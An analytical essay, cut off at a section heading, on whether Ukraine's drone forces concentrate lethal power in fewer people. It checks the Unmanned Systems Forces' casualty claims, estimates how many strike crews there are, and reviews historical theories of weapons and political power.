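# Small drone forces and the number of people needed to wield military power

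## What is the argument that drones put lethal force in fewer hands?

Using an army has usually required the cooperation of a great many armed people, and some writers now argue that cheap attack drones are reducing that number. The argument is based on an observation from Ukraine, where a separate drone branch called the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) makes up 2.5% of the armed forces and claims to have caused about a third of Russian losses (killed and wounded) in the year to June 2026. Both figures come from a Reuters interview with the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, as relayed in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026).

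The economist Noah Smith put forward an early version of this argument before the war, in *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven’t seen*. He wrote that even Stalin and Mao had to win hearts and minds to hold power, and that autonomous drone armies that cost less than infantry might change that. He added that the drones of his day were still remote-controlled by people. The drones behind the Ukrainian figures also have crews, so the argument from Ukraine is more modest than Smith's and requires only that the operators be few.

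### How an FPV strike works

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera, and usually crashes the drone into its target. Both armies began using FPV drones in late 2022 and had come to depend on them by 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes his team's drones, which had four propellers, measured seven to twelve inches along each side, and carried up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during his six months on a Ukrainian strike crew in 2024 and 2025.

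A strike normally begins when a separate reconnaissance crew finds a target with its own drone. The command post then passes the target to the strike crew's navigator. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian drone manufacturer, says the navigator leads the crew and needs the most experience, because he has to turn what the command post tells him into directions a pilot can follow.

Another crew member mounts and connects the explosive charge. Units call this person an explosives engineer, a sapper or a spotter. The Ukrainian drone unit K-2 trains its spotters from scratch in two weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025), and they work beside the pilot so that the pilot can concentrate on flying. Crews discover many faults at this stage. Jajcay estimates that a quarter of the drones could not take off, most often because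 of a bad radio receiver or video transmitter. A working drone might also have to wait, since as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of radio frequencies and it could take half an hour for one to come free.

Cheap FPV drones carry no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relies on knowledge of the terrain and the navigator's directions. The navigator usually watches video from both the FPV drone and the reconnaissance drone, and tells the pilot that the target is, for example, to the right of a tree or behind a building. RSI Europe notes that the pilot may never see the target directly. Close to the ground, hills and buildings cut the radio link, so a pilot who expects to lose it will sometimes climb, aim the drone and let inertia carry it the rest of the way. The FPV drone's video ends on impact, so someone with another camera has to confirm the hit, which then goes into Delta,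 Ukraine's battlefield information system.

In good conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to impact. The drone reached the right target and exploded in 43% of sorties, and enemy jamming brought it down in 31%. The success rate drops to between 20 and 30% if the count includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are immune to jamming, but Jajcay estimates that they cost about twice as much, and their pilots have to avoid snagging the cable. Longer-range crews are similar but have one more member. Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* describes a crew of pilot, navigator, technician and sapper who hunt trucks 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front.

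Sources disagree about how much of this work rests on one person. Armies normally divide responsibility for the steps of a strike (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) among different people. The Cove's *Doctrine vs reality*, published on the Australian Army's professional-development site, argues that an FPV drone makes the pilot responsible for all of them. Jajcay and RSI Europe describe other people directing the pilot throughout. In OSW's *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, a human operator at a command post decides whether to strike. The Cove's concern is legal authority, and a pilot flying alone at speed may well make the final judgement. But the crew accounts are better evidence of who has to take part, and according to them an ordinary strike needs a reconnaissance crew, a command post and at least three people at the launch site.

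### The USF and the other drone crews

Ukrainian brigades had drone units well before the USF existed. OSW dates the first strike-drone companies to the beginning of 2023 and counts more than 60 drone formations of various sizes. These crews answer to their brigade and fight on its part of the front. They varied widely in quality, partly because units crowdfunded some of their drones, and a brigade with a famous commander could raise more money.

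Ukraine's government wanted the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF) to spread the methods of the best units to the rest. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree to begin establishing the branch on 6 February 2024 and announced it in that evening's address, *I signed a decree initiating the establishment of a separate branch* (2024). Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi became its first commander on 10 June. The next day, the military presented the branch in Kyiv, with drones for air, sea and land. Sukharevskyi compared the moment to the creation of air forces, according to Kyiv Independent's *‘We set a precedent.’ Ukraine officially presents Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). Zelenskyy signed the decree that formally created the USF later that month, according to Gwara Media's *Zelenskyy approves creation of Unmanned Systems Forces within Armed Forces of Ukraine*. Russia set up its own elite drone organisation,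 Rubikon, the same year.

Sukharevskyi said in June 2024 that the USF had over 3,000 personnel, according to Long War Journal's *Ukraine’s new Unmanned Systems Forces takes shape*, which also reported his plans. That number fits the phrase "a few thousand", but the USF was still recruiting, did not expect to reach full combat capability until the end of the year, and has grown since. Sukharevskyi intended to draw 80% of his people from new recruits and hand-pick the rest from existing units, and he promised not to strip the brigades of their crews. The USF was to plan drone operations (which probably meant long-range strikes inside Russia and attacks on ships), write a common doctrine, improve training and supply, and support the brigades.

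In June 2025, the USF formed a joint command with the Drone Line, a group of Ukraine's most effective drone units, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unites Unmanned Systems Forces with top 'Drone Line' units*. Later claims refer to this enlarged grouping. The Unmanned Systems Forces website credits it with every third confirmed Russian loss, and the share for November 2026 in UA.News' *New Record* (2026) is slightly lower, at 20,025 of 68,104. Brovdi says that the Delta system has verified his totals and that they exclude every other unit, according to UNN's *The Unmanned Systems Forces eliminated more than 50,000 occupiers during the autumn* (2026). The famous ratio therefore compares a selected grouping with the rest of the armed forces, which also have drone crews.

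### Four premises and a conclusion

In this argument, lethal capacity means the ability to kill or wound on a given scale in a given time. Casualties inflicted are an imperfect measure of it. A controller is any person, group or AI system that tries to direct armed force to its own ends.

1. Drones do most of the killing.
2. Few people operate the drones.
3. Whoever directs the lethal capacity can impose their will.
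4. The specialists who operate the drones can be won over or bypassed.

Therefore a controller needs the cooperation of fewer people than before.

On the claim about killing, OSW attributes 70 to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) gives a higher official figure of about 90%, but that is the drone share of strikes, not casualties. Roughly one in five of the million or so strikes the ministry counted in the first part of 2026 killed or seriously wounded a Russian soldier. The best confirmation would be records of what caused each death and wound, kept by people with no stake in the reputation of drones. Evidence that other weapons had already done much of the damage would count against that claim. Jajcay reports that the vast majority of his team's sorties went against targets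 that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit. That is one team on one sector, and the earlier weapon was sometimes itself a drone, but it shows how a tally of FPV hits can overstate what FPV drones added.

OSW cites Ukrainian military sources for the claim that around a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front where dozens of soldiers used to sit in trenches. Counting only the operators, this is a saving of several to one. The office of the President of Ukraine credits a single strike crew with more than 800 targets between July 2024 and March 2025. Skill seems to explain part of such results. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a report based on interviews in Ukraine, found that interviewees commonly attributed up to 80% of a mission's success to the pilot. This is a rule of thumb that nobody has measured, but it explains why people think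 of drone pilots as a cadre, a small, trained body of specialists on whom a larger force depends.

The same report also contains evidence against this argument. Ukraine has trained tens of thousands of drone operators, and three volunteer organisations alone say they have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022, in skills from piloting to engineering and countermeasures. The basic course for pilots lasts about five weeks, although real proficiency takes longer. In a later post on his blog Noahpinion, *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith cites reports that Ukraine keeps very little infantry forward, but he also observes that the drone is coming to be regarded as the infantryman's basic weapon. If every infantryman ends up with a drone, there will be as many operators as infantrymen. Confirming the premise would require a headcount of the same units, over the same months,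 as the losses they claim, including navigators, sappers and reconnaissance crews.

The claim about imposing one's will moves the argument from war to politics. The Ukrainian figures measure how well drone crews stop an invading army's soldiers and vehicles. Someone who controls a drone force at home wants other things, such as ministries that carry out instructions and a city that goes back to work. Anyone who holds the premise has to show that the ability to stop an army brings the ability to get this cooperation. The evidence here is mostly historical. Cases in which a small force with much of a country's firepower took and kept the capital would support the premise, especially if the rest of the army was hostile. The premise would be weaker if, in other cases, such a force lost despite its firepower because officials, other soldiers or crowds would not obey.

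### Winning people over, bypassing them, and keeping them out of the way

Winning people over means getting their cooperation through loyalty, pay, orders, threats or deception. Bypassing them means making their cooperation unnecessary, either by replacing them or by taking control of what they operate. Deception counts as winning people over because those deceived still do the work.

A second distinction is between people who must act for the controller to succeed and people who need only stand aside. Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stop the new parliament from meeting. In the past he would have needed 2,000 soldiers to surround the building. Now he orders a drone company of 100 to attack anyone who approaches it. Those 100 must act, as must the officers who relay the order and the depot staff who hand out the explosives. The 4,000 soldiers in a garrison outside the city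 must stand aside, because they could end the plan in an afternoon by driving into the capital. The president might win over the drone company by promoting its commander or by telling the crews that the members of parliament are foreign agents. He could bypass the crews by having software fly the drones or by paying a technician to take over their control links.

One way to judge whether specialists can be won over is to compare how specialist units and ordinary conscripts responded to similar orders in past coups and crackdowns. If the specialists refused as often, their small number would help the controller less than it seems to. Whether specialists can be bypassed depends on how many people a drone unit still needs as software takes over parts of the job. Ukrainian designers are working on terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after a person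 has chosen the target. This relieves the pilot of the hardest few hundred metres but does not by itself remove the pilot, and any estimate of how many fewer people the unit needs should also count any new technicians it comes to depend on.

The conclusion also depends on who is counted. In the example, the drones reduce the force at the parliament from 2,000 people to 100, but the president still has to keep 4,000 soldiers in their garrison. Fear of the drones might keep them there, or the sight of 100 people holding a parliament hostage might bring them out sooner.

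## How much of the killing do drone operators do, and how many of them are there?

The USF claims it caused a third of Russian losses in the year to June 2026. It bases this claim on its own records, which Reuters could not independently verify (*Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, 2026).

The USF's claims can be roughly checked against the Ukrainian General Staff's running total of Russian losses from all causes. That total was 1,345,240 on 14 May 2026, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026), and 1,656,343 on 30 November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). UA.News reports that 449,404 of those losses occurred in 2026, which means about 138,000 occurred between New Year and 14 May. At that pace, the total for January to May would be roughly 156,000. The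 USF claims 50,900 for those five months, or 33% of that estimate. The two tallies are therefore consistent, but both come from the Ukrainian military, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

The USF claimed 20,025 Russian losses for November 2026 (7,354 killed and 12,671 wounded), which was 29% of all the Russian losses Ukraine claimed that month. The USF's monthly count had roughly doubled since the spring, but its share slipped because Ukraine's total claim had more than doubled. The count was still rising in early December, when the USF announced a record 875 Russian personnel struck in a single day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Striking 875 Russian Personnel* (2026).

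Press reports often describe all these losses as deaths. Brovdi's totals combine irrecoverable losses, mainly the dead, with sanitary losses, soldiers wounded badly enough to leave the line for treatment. Kyiv Post quotes him counting the 100,082 Russian losses in the USF's first year under his command this way, and the 50,900 almost certainly includes the wounded too. Reuters wrote that the drone forces had killed 50,900 Russians. If 37% of these losses were deaths, as in November, the drone forces killed about 19,000, and the cost of killing one Russian soldier was about $2,500 rather than the $918 Reuters gives.

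Other outlets also confuse casualties with deaths. The title of UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026) refers to deaths, but the article is about casualties. The Ukrainian magazine Focus, however, warned readers in *Дроноводи ЗСУ б'ють рекорди* (2026) not to mistake the USF's autumn total of 50,266 for deaths.

### How a strike enters the record

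Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield and a record of strikes. Crews enter the results of their missions, and since early 2026 a module called Mission Control has replaced two of their paper forms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Commanders from company level to the General Staff can see the results. The tally of targets includes soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and enemy drones shot down, so it is much larger than the tally of casualties.

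To earn credit under the government's reward scheme, a crew also needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). In the first of a pair the newspaper describes from April 2026, an attack drone closes on a soldier in a field, who raises his hands and runs before the picture cuts out. In the second, a surveillance drone films his body and zooms in on his face. Commanders then verify what their crews have logged, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander proposes “Standard-10” for every strike crew in country* (2026).

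These rules exclude some real casualties. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*, gives the example of a drone that flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside. If nobody films the bodies, the crew gets no credit for them. Ukrainian officials often cite such cases as a reason to think the true number is higher.

But counts made under these rules can also be too high. A camera can show that a man has fallen without showing how badly he is hurt. Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that some of the wounded may eventually return to the battlefield. If two crews hit the same soldier an hour apart, someone has to compare their videos to avoid counting him twice. Even a perfect video of a death does not establish how much the last drone contributed if another weapon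 had struck first, as happened with most of Jajcay's targets.

The video requirement probably prevents crews from inventing casualties on a large scale, but the same armed forces both submit and check the videos. The USF has published its results on a website since July 2025 and updates them about every five minutes, according to Kyiv Independent's *'Online Killboard'*. Anyone can look up a unit's total there, but they have to trust the military that each entry is a separate casualty.

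### What a confirmed hit is worth

Ukraine's government introduced a points scheme for drone teams in August 2024. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on drones, spare parts and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Cleave (2026) reported in The Telegraph that in early 2026 a unit got 8 points for wounding a Russian soldier, 12 for killing one, 25 for hitting a drone operator, 40 for destroying a tank and 120 for capturing a soldier with a drone. About 400 units took part and could see their rank on a leaderboard.

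The equipment comes on top of what the state supplies anyway. Deliveries amounted to 181,000 items within a single year, and about 95% of Ukraine's drone units use them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*. A unit that reports more hits therefore gets more drones, which it can use to make more hits. It also gets 50% more points if it reports a wounded man as dead.

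The scheme affects what crews attack as well as what they report. A drone soldier named Serhiy told the Kyiv Independent that strikes on infantry once earned so few points that some operators hesitated to make them and waited for heavier equipment. He also said that competition can push people to chase scores when another decision would make more tactical sense. In autumn 2025, the government doubled the reward for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. Ukraine's digital ministry counted 18,023 Russian soldiers hit by drones in September, 24,687 in October and 33,019 in December, according to Kabachynskyi.

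This increase had other causes besides the new prices. Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead, so crews had more soldiers and fewer tanks to aim at. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under. If crews killed more soldiers partly because they had stopped waiting for tanks, the increase overstates how much more lethal they became.

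Senior officials also have reasons to want high figures. Brovdi is trying to double the size of his branch, and the website that publishes its results opens with a banner advertising 15,000 jobs. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has set a goal of up to 50,000 Russian losses a month. Ukraine also hopes to trade its drone expertise for foreign military support. Everyone who handles a claim between the launch site and the president's office therefore benefits if it is accepted. That doesn't mean anyone has falsified the count, and units that compete for the same equipment have some reason to object when a rival cheats.

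### The share that belongs to drones of every kind

Officials make even larger claims for all drones combined, including those of ordinary brigades. The figures range from 60 to 90 percent, partly because they describe different things.

General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in December 2025 that unmanned systems accounted for about 60% of targets hit. UNN's headline, *Unmanned systems account for up to 60% of enemy casualties*, refers to casualties instead of targets. Less than two months later, Ukrainian officials claimed that drones accounted for more than 80% of targets destroyed, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The front had not changed enough to explain the increase, so the officials had probably counted differently. The defence ministry's 90% is also a share of strikes, but President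 Zelenskyy used the same figure for people on 17 March 2026, when he said that drones caused 90% of Russian losses at the front, according to NV.

Estimates from outside Ukraine are lower. OSW, citing a New York Times article of March 2025, attributes 70 to 80% of Russian casualties to drones. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau gave the same range in January 2026 for the killed and injured on both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The bureau is an intelligence service of a country that supports Ukraine, but it gains nothing from the reputation of a particular Ukrainian unit.

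The estimated range for drones' share of losses was the same in January 2026 as in March 2025, even though Ukraine's monthly count of soldiers hit by drones doubled between July and December 2025. This is a little suspicious. Either losses to other weapons grew at the same rate, or people were repeating a familiar number.

The problem with Ukraine's own count is that it nearly matches an outside estimate of Russian casualties from all causes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that drones killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russians between January and mid-July 2026, or roughly 30,000 a month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, estimates that Russia suffered just over 30,000 casualties a month from all causes in 2026, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026). If both were right,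 artillery, mines, bombs and rifles would have caused almost no casualties. The figures are even harder to reconcile because CSIS includes the missing and the lightly wounded, whom the ministry leaves out.

The figures for April 2026 have the same problem. Defence officials told The Washington Post that drones had killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians that month. Zelenskyy said more than 35,000 were killed and seriously wounded, which NV reports simply as Russia's losses. One of these sources may have used the drone count as the total.

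CSIS put Russian casualties up to December 2025 at nearly 1.2 million, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the General Staff's figures imply about 1.21 million by the end of that year. This gives some support to the General Staff's totals, at least if CSIS did not rely heavily on Ukrainian numbers. Part of the drone count is therefore likely to come from double counting or from including men who soon returned to duty. An estimate that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties is more believable than one of 90% or more. No published estimate traces each death and wound to its cause, so even the lower range is a judgement by informed people and could be wrong by a good deal.

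CSIS's figures stop in June, so they cannot confirm the 68,104 losses that Ukraine claimed for November. The USF's 29% depends on that number, which is more than twice CSIS's monthly rate for the first half of the year.

### How much of this the USF does

Crews outside the USF cause most drone casualties. In December 2025, drones hit 35,000 Russian soldiers by Zelenskyy's count, and Brovdi claimed about 13,000 of them, or 37%, for the USF. For January to May 2026, the 50,900 Russian losses attributed to the USF are about 34% of the total that the defence ministry's average rate implies for all drones. Even on the estimates most favourable to the USF, in which it causes a third of all Russian losses and drones cause only 70%, other crews would cause slightly more than half of the drone casualties.

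News reports make this hard to see because they use the branch's name for all drone operators. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Systems Forces Hit 180,000 Targets in May* credits the USF with the defence ministry's May total for all drone units. The USF could not have hit that many targets in May, since Brovdi claims only 176,500 from January to May.

That comparison also shows that USF crews concentrate on soldiers more than other drone crews do. Drone units of every kind hit about 710,000 targets in those five months, and the USF accounted for a quarter of the targets and about a third of the human losses. According to Litnarovych in *Ukraine's USF Say Areas 1,500–2,000 km Inside Russia*, Brovdi told the BBC in April 2026 that his branch accounted for a third of all targets destroyed. The ministry's count does not support that, unless he meant a narrower kind of target. His claim about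 losses fits the other figures better.

### The people who work with drones

The USF had about 15,000 people in spring 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Brovdi's figure of 2.5% gives the same number if the armed forces have 600,000 members, and 22,500 if they have 900,000. The branch's recruitment drive supports the smaller figure. In October 2025, the USF advertised 15,000 new posts, only half of them combat roles, and aimed to reach 5% of Ukraine's defence forces. If 15,000 recruits would roughly double its share, it already had about 15,000 people.

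Ukraine's armed forces say about 80,000 people take part in drone operations in some capacity. They work in the USF, in dedicated drone units in more than a hundred brigades, and in nearly five hundred battalions and regiments. Some sources give a figure of 40,000 to 80,000 for the USF alone, but that is hard to reconcile with the USF's 2.5% share of the armed forces and probably refers to this wider workforce.

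The number of pilots is secret. Operators who spoke to Kyiv Post guessed that between 25,000 and 40,000 were active across all services. The USF advertises about one pilot job for every two non-flying jobs. At that ratio, a workforce of 80,000 would include about 27,000 pilots, near the bottom of the operators' range. The USF's own workforce of 15,000 would include about 5,000.

A small share of the armed forces therefore does much of the killing, but the concentration is less extreme than the USF's famous ratio of 2.5% of the people to a third of the losses suggests. If the armed forces number between 600,000 and 900,000, the 80,000 people in drone work are 9 to 13% of them, and they cause perhaps three-quarters of Russian casualties. A member of the USF is responsible for roughly twice as many losses as the average person in drone work.

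### An estimate of the strike crews

Many of those 80,000 people never launch an attack drone at a soldier. We can estimate how many do from the number of losses and the number an average crew inflicts.

Brovdi gave the averages in May 2026, when he proposed Standard 10, a target of ten confirmed hits on soldiers a month for every strike crew in Ukraine. He said the average crew in Ukraine's defence forces made about three such hits a month, compared with 15.2 for crews of the same type in the USF. Crews in Phoenix, a border-guard unit, averaged 22.3, and those in his own former unit, the 414th Brigade, averaged 30.6. *Ukraine's drone commander proposes universal Standard 10 formula for UAV crews* (Buderatskyi, 2026) translates all these figures as soldiers killed, whereas NV's account of the same interview gives them as soldiers hit.

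The 50,900 losses credited to the USF over five months average 10,180 a month. At 15.2 a month per crew, that takes about 670 crews. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine's 4th Heavy Brigade assigns its trainee pilots to three-person drone sections. An ordinary FPV team also has three people, and longer-range crews have four. At three or four people per crew, 670 crews come to between 2,000 and 2,700 people.

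If drones inflict 35,000 losses a month and the average crew inflicts three, there are about 11,700 crews, or 35,000 to 47,000 people. Brovdi did not specify whether his average of three includes the USF's own crews. If it doesn't, the other crews account for only about 24,800 losses a month, and the total falls to about 8,900 crews.

| Strike crews | Losses a month | Losses per crew | Crews | People, at three to four per crew |
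|---|---|---|---|---|
| USF, January to May 2026 | 10,180 | 15.2 | 670 | 2,000–2,700 |
| USF, November 2026, at the same rate per crew | 20,025 | 15.2 | 1,320 | 4,000–5,300 |
| All units, if the average of 3 includes the USF | 35,000 | 3 | 11,700 | 35,000–47,000 |
| All units, if the average of 3 leaves out the USF | 35,000 | 3, and 15.2 in the USF | 8,900 | 27,000–36,000 |

The estimate assumes that strike crews caused all the losses and that Brovdi's averages apply to the same months. It also assumes that he divided by all crews, including those that were resting or had hit nobody. If he divided only by crews on duty, the estimate leaves out the relief crews. If the USF inflated its total and its average per crew by the same proportion, the estimated number of crews would not change.

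Brovdi's forecast for Standard 10 is a check on the larger number. He said that if most crews made ten hits a month, Ukraine would destroy twice as many soldiers as Russia can mobilise. CSIS puts Russian recruitment at about 27,000 a month, and Kabachynskyi gives 30,000 to 40,000. Destroying twice that many, or 54,000 to 80,000 soldiers a month, would take 5,400 to 8,000 crews at ten hits each. If that is "most crews", a total of roughly 9,000 to 12,000 crews is about right.

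The number of pilots is also consistent with there being around 10,000 strike crews. Those crews need about 10,000 pilots at a time, and operators believe that 25,000 to 40,000 pilots are active. The rest would be flying reconnaissance drones, bombers and interceptors, or waiting to relieve another pilot.

The estimate leaves out the reconnaissance crews that strike crews depend on. If each USF strike crew had its own reconnaissance crew of the same size, the total would rise from between 2,000 and 2,700 people to between 4,000 and 5,400. Strike crews make up only 13 to 18% of the branch's 15,000 people, and many of the others repair drones, build charges, train recruits or staff command posts.

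### Why USF crews score five times the average

If every drone crew matched the 414th Brigade's rate of 30.6 losses a month, inflicting all 35,000 monthly losses would take only about 1,140 crews, or 3,400 to 4,600 people. Someone who expects lethal capacity to concentrate further could reasonably cite this estimate.

Whether it is realistic depends on why the crews differ so much. Brovdi blames how ordinary crews work. He says an average of three means that "something isn't working". He insists that a crew can hit ten soldiers a month in any sector, and believes ordinary crews could do so without more resources. If he is right, skill and organisation explain the gap, and the best crews are hard to replace.

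The gap has other possible explanations. The USF is made up of selected units, so its average was bound to be high. High-scoring units also earn more equipment through the points scheme, which helps them stay ahead. Brigade crews have to support their own infantry wherever the brigade is holding the front, and may spend more of their sorties on vehicles, shelters or enemy drones. The USF accounts for a larger share of the soldiers hit than of all targets hit, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from what its crews choose to attack.

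The published figures don't show how much of the difference between units comes from skill rather than drone supply or choice of target. Finding out would require swapping crews between a brigade and the USF, or giving both the same drones on the same sector, and comparing the results. Until then, it is risky to multiply the best unit's rate by a larger number of crews. A thousand more crews as good as the 414th's would also be competing for the same limited number of Russian soldiers in the open.

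"A few thousand" is accurate only for the people who prepared, launched and flew the drones behind the USF's share of Russian losses. They numbered between 2,000 and 2,700, or perhaps twice as many by November 2026. The figure is too low for the USF as a whole, which has at least 15,000 members, and far too low for the crews behind drone casualties in general, who number somewhere between 27,000 and 47,000. A controller who won over every strike crew in the USF would still face a larger number of armed drone crews who answer to brigade commanders across the country.

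### Both sides are adding people

The USF made up only 2.5% of the armed forces in June 2026, eight months after it began recruiting to reach 5%. Brovdi still plans to meet that target, which would give the USF about 30,000 members. He told Reuters that he also wants more drones in the rest of the army.

Russia's drone forces are larger and growing faster, if Ukrainian intelligence is right. Syrskyi put them at 80,000 people in January 2026 (Lanchukovska, 2026, *In 2026, Russia plans to double the number of unmanned systems troops*) and at 101,000 in April (Terajima, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500*). Brovdi put them at 114,000 in early May, up from 86,000 at New Year (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). He warned that some of these numbers might be false or inflated, but thought the trend was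 real.

These totals count everyone with a drone-related job, so they can be compared with Ukraine's 80,000 but not with the size of its strike crews or of an elite organisation such as Rubikon. Russia has just over 700,000 troops in Ukraine. If all 114,000 of its drone personnel were among them, they would make up about one in six of those troops.

Syrskyi expects Russia to have 165,500 drone personnel by the end of 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030. Brovdi projects 168,000 by the end of 2026. In November, Russia was still expanding the structure of its drone branch, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). If Russia meets its 2026 target, its drone units will have about twice as many people as Ukraine had in all its drone work that spring.

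## Did earlier weapons change how many people a ruler needed?

Like Ukraine's drone crews, artillery crews in both world wars were a small part of the army but did much of its killing. Bomber and missile crews later had far more destructive power per person than any drone pilot. If concentrating destructive power in a few people lets rulers do without the cooperation of others, there should be evidence of it in these earlier cases.

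### How weapons might shape politics

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed one theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought that wealth and rank ultimately depend on the ability to compel people by violence. His main measure was the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses in war.

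If a kingdom of ten million people fights with 50,000 armoured horsemen, 0.5% of its people are in the army. If it needs a million riflemen instead, the share is 10%, and almost every extended family has someone in the army. The king then has to keep a million armed men fed and willing to fight, and they can ask for land, pay or votes in return. Andreski therefore expected societies with a larger share of their people in the army to be more equal.

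He also considered how easily armed men can suppress unarmed ones. He expected growing armed forces to bring stricter hierarchy, and he feared that modern transport and organised troops would make it fairly easy to subdue the world's population. A ruler who needs a million soldiers can therefore still concede very little if the soldiers obey and civilians cannot resist.

Carroll Quigley, a historian at Georgetown University, distinguished specialist weapons from amateur weapons. Specialist weapons, such as the medieval knight's horse and armour, are expensive and take years to master. Almost anyone can buy and learn to use amateur weapons, such as the cheap firearms of the late nineteenth century. Quigley argued that the United States had become a democracy because, around 1880, guns were so widespread that no minority could make a majority obey. Saint-Andre (2004), in *Weapons and Freedom*,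 summarises his view that costly elite weapons appeared around 3000 BCE and roughly coincided with the early empires.

Andreski's ratio counts the soldiers who must act for a ruler. Quigley was more concerned with everyone who could resist and so must stand aside. A new weapon can change one number without changing the other. A king who replaced his infantry with 500 machine-gunners would need fewer soldiers but would still have to worry about subjects who kept rifles at home.

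Smith (2014) combined the two ideas in an essay about Stalin, Mao and drone armies, which appeared on his blog as *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* and in Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven’t seen*. In the Quartz version, he described a warrior-nobleman of around 1400 who has trained all his life and is then shot by a farmer with two weeks of training. Smith argued that from then on, winning wars depended less on the loyalty of a few noblemen and more on motivating large numbers of ordinary people.

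Smith anticipated the objection that tanks, artillery and bombers should already have ended this "Age of the Gun". He replied that these weapons cost too much, so guerrillas with cheap rifles could still outlast a rich country, as they had in Iraq and Afghanistan. He predicted that cheap autonomous drones would end this advantage, and that their owners could then refuse to pay taxes. He admitted that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship might have liberated ordinary people instead of the gun. By November 2025 he had written on Noahpinion that his predictions were spectacularly confirmed. The war in Ukraine confirms much of what he expected on the battlefield, but it is not evidence for his political prediction.

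### The rise and decline of mass armies

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested whether technology explains the size of armies. They collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting each country only while it was a great power. Their second measure, the number of troops divided by the population, is close to Andreski's ratio. These are their averages for years of war:

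| Century | Troops | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

These numbers conflict with Smith's history. Infantry with guns dominated European battlefields for centuries while the share of the population under arms hardly changed. Some rulers also avoided depending on their own subjects by hiring foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army in this period. Quigley's chronology fits the numbers better, since he paired the musket armies of 1520 to 1800 with dynastic monarchies and dated the democratic mass army from 1800. But even 1800 is early, since France's revolutionary army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, or 2.7% of the population, while in the First World War France mobilised more than five million, or over 15%.

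Onorato and colleagues think the railway made armies of millions possible. Earlier armies had to feed themselves from the land they marched through, and an army that large would soon have starved. Trains could bring food and ammunition, and the telegraph allowed generals to command forces of that size. In the late twentieth century, guided weapons could hit targets from far away, which made gathering soldiers in one place less useful and more dangerous.

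They tested this by looking for changes within each country after three dates. After 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways, wartime armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, around when effective cruise missiles became available, armies shrank by about 1.2 million and the share fell by 2 percentage points. They found no significant change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. When they measured the technologies directly, each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and countries that had acquired cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share of their people.

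The railway result holds in most of the robustness checks. The missile result is weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and the association disappears if both world wars are left out. Measures of nuclear weapons give similar results, so the cruise missile measure probably reflects several technologies that arrived at about the same time.

Even the strong result concerns only the size of armies and leaves out the police, on whom a ruler relies heavily at home. The data can show that a government wanted fewer soldiers for a foreign war, but not that it needed the consent of fewer people to govern.

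### Artillery in the world wars

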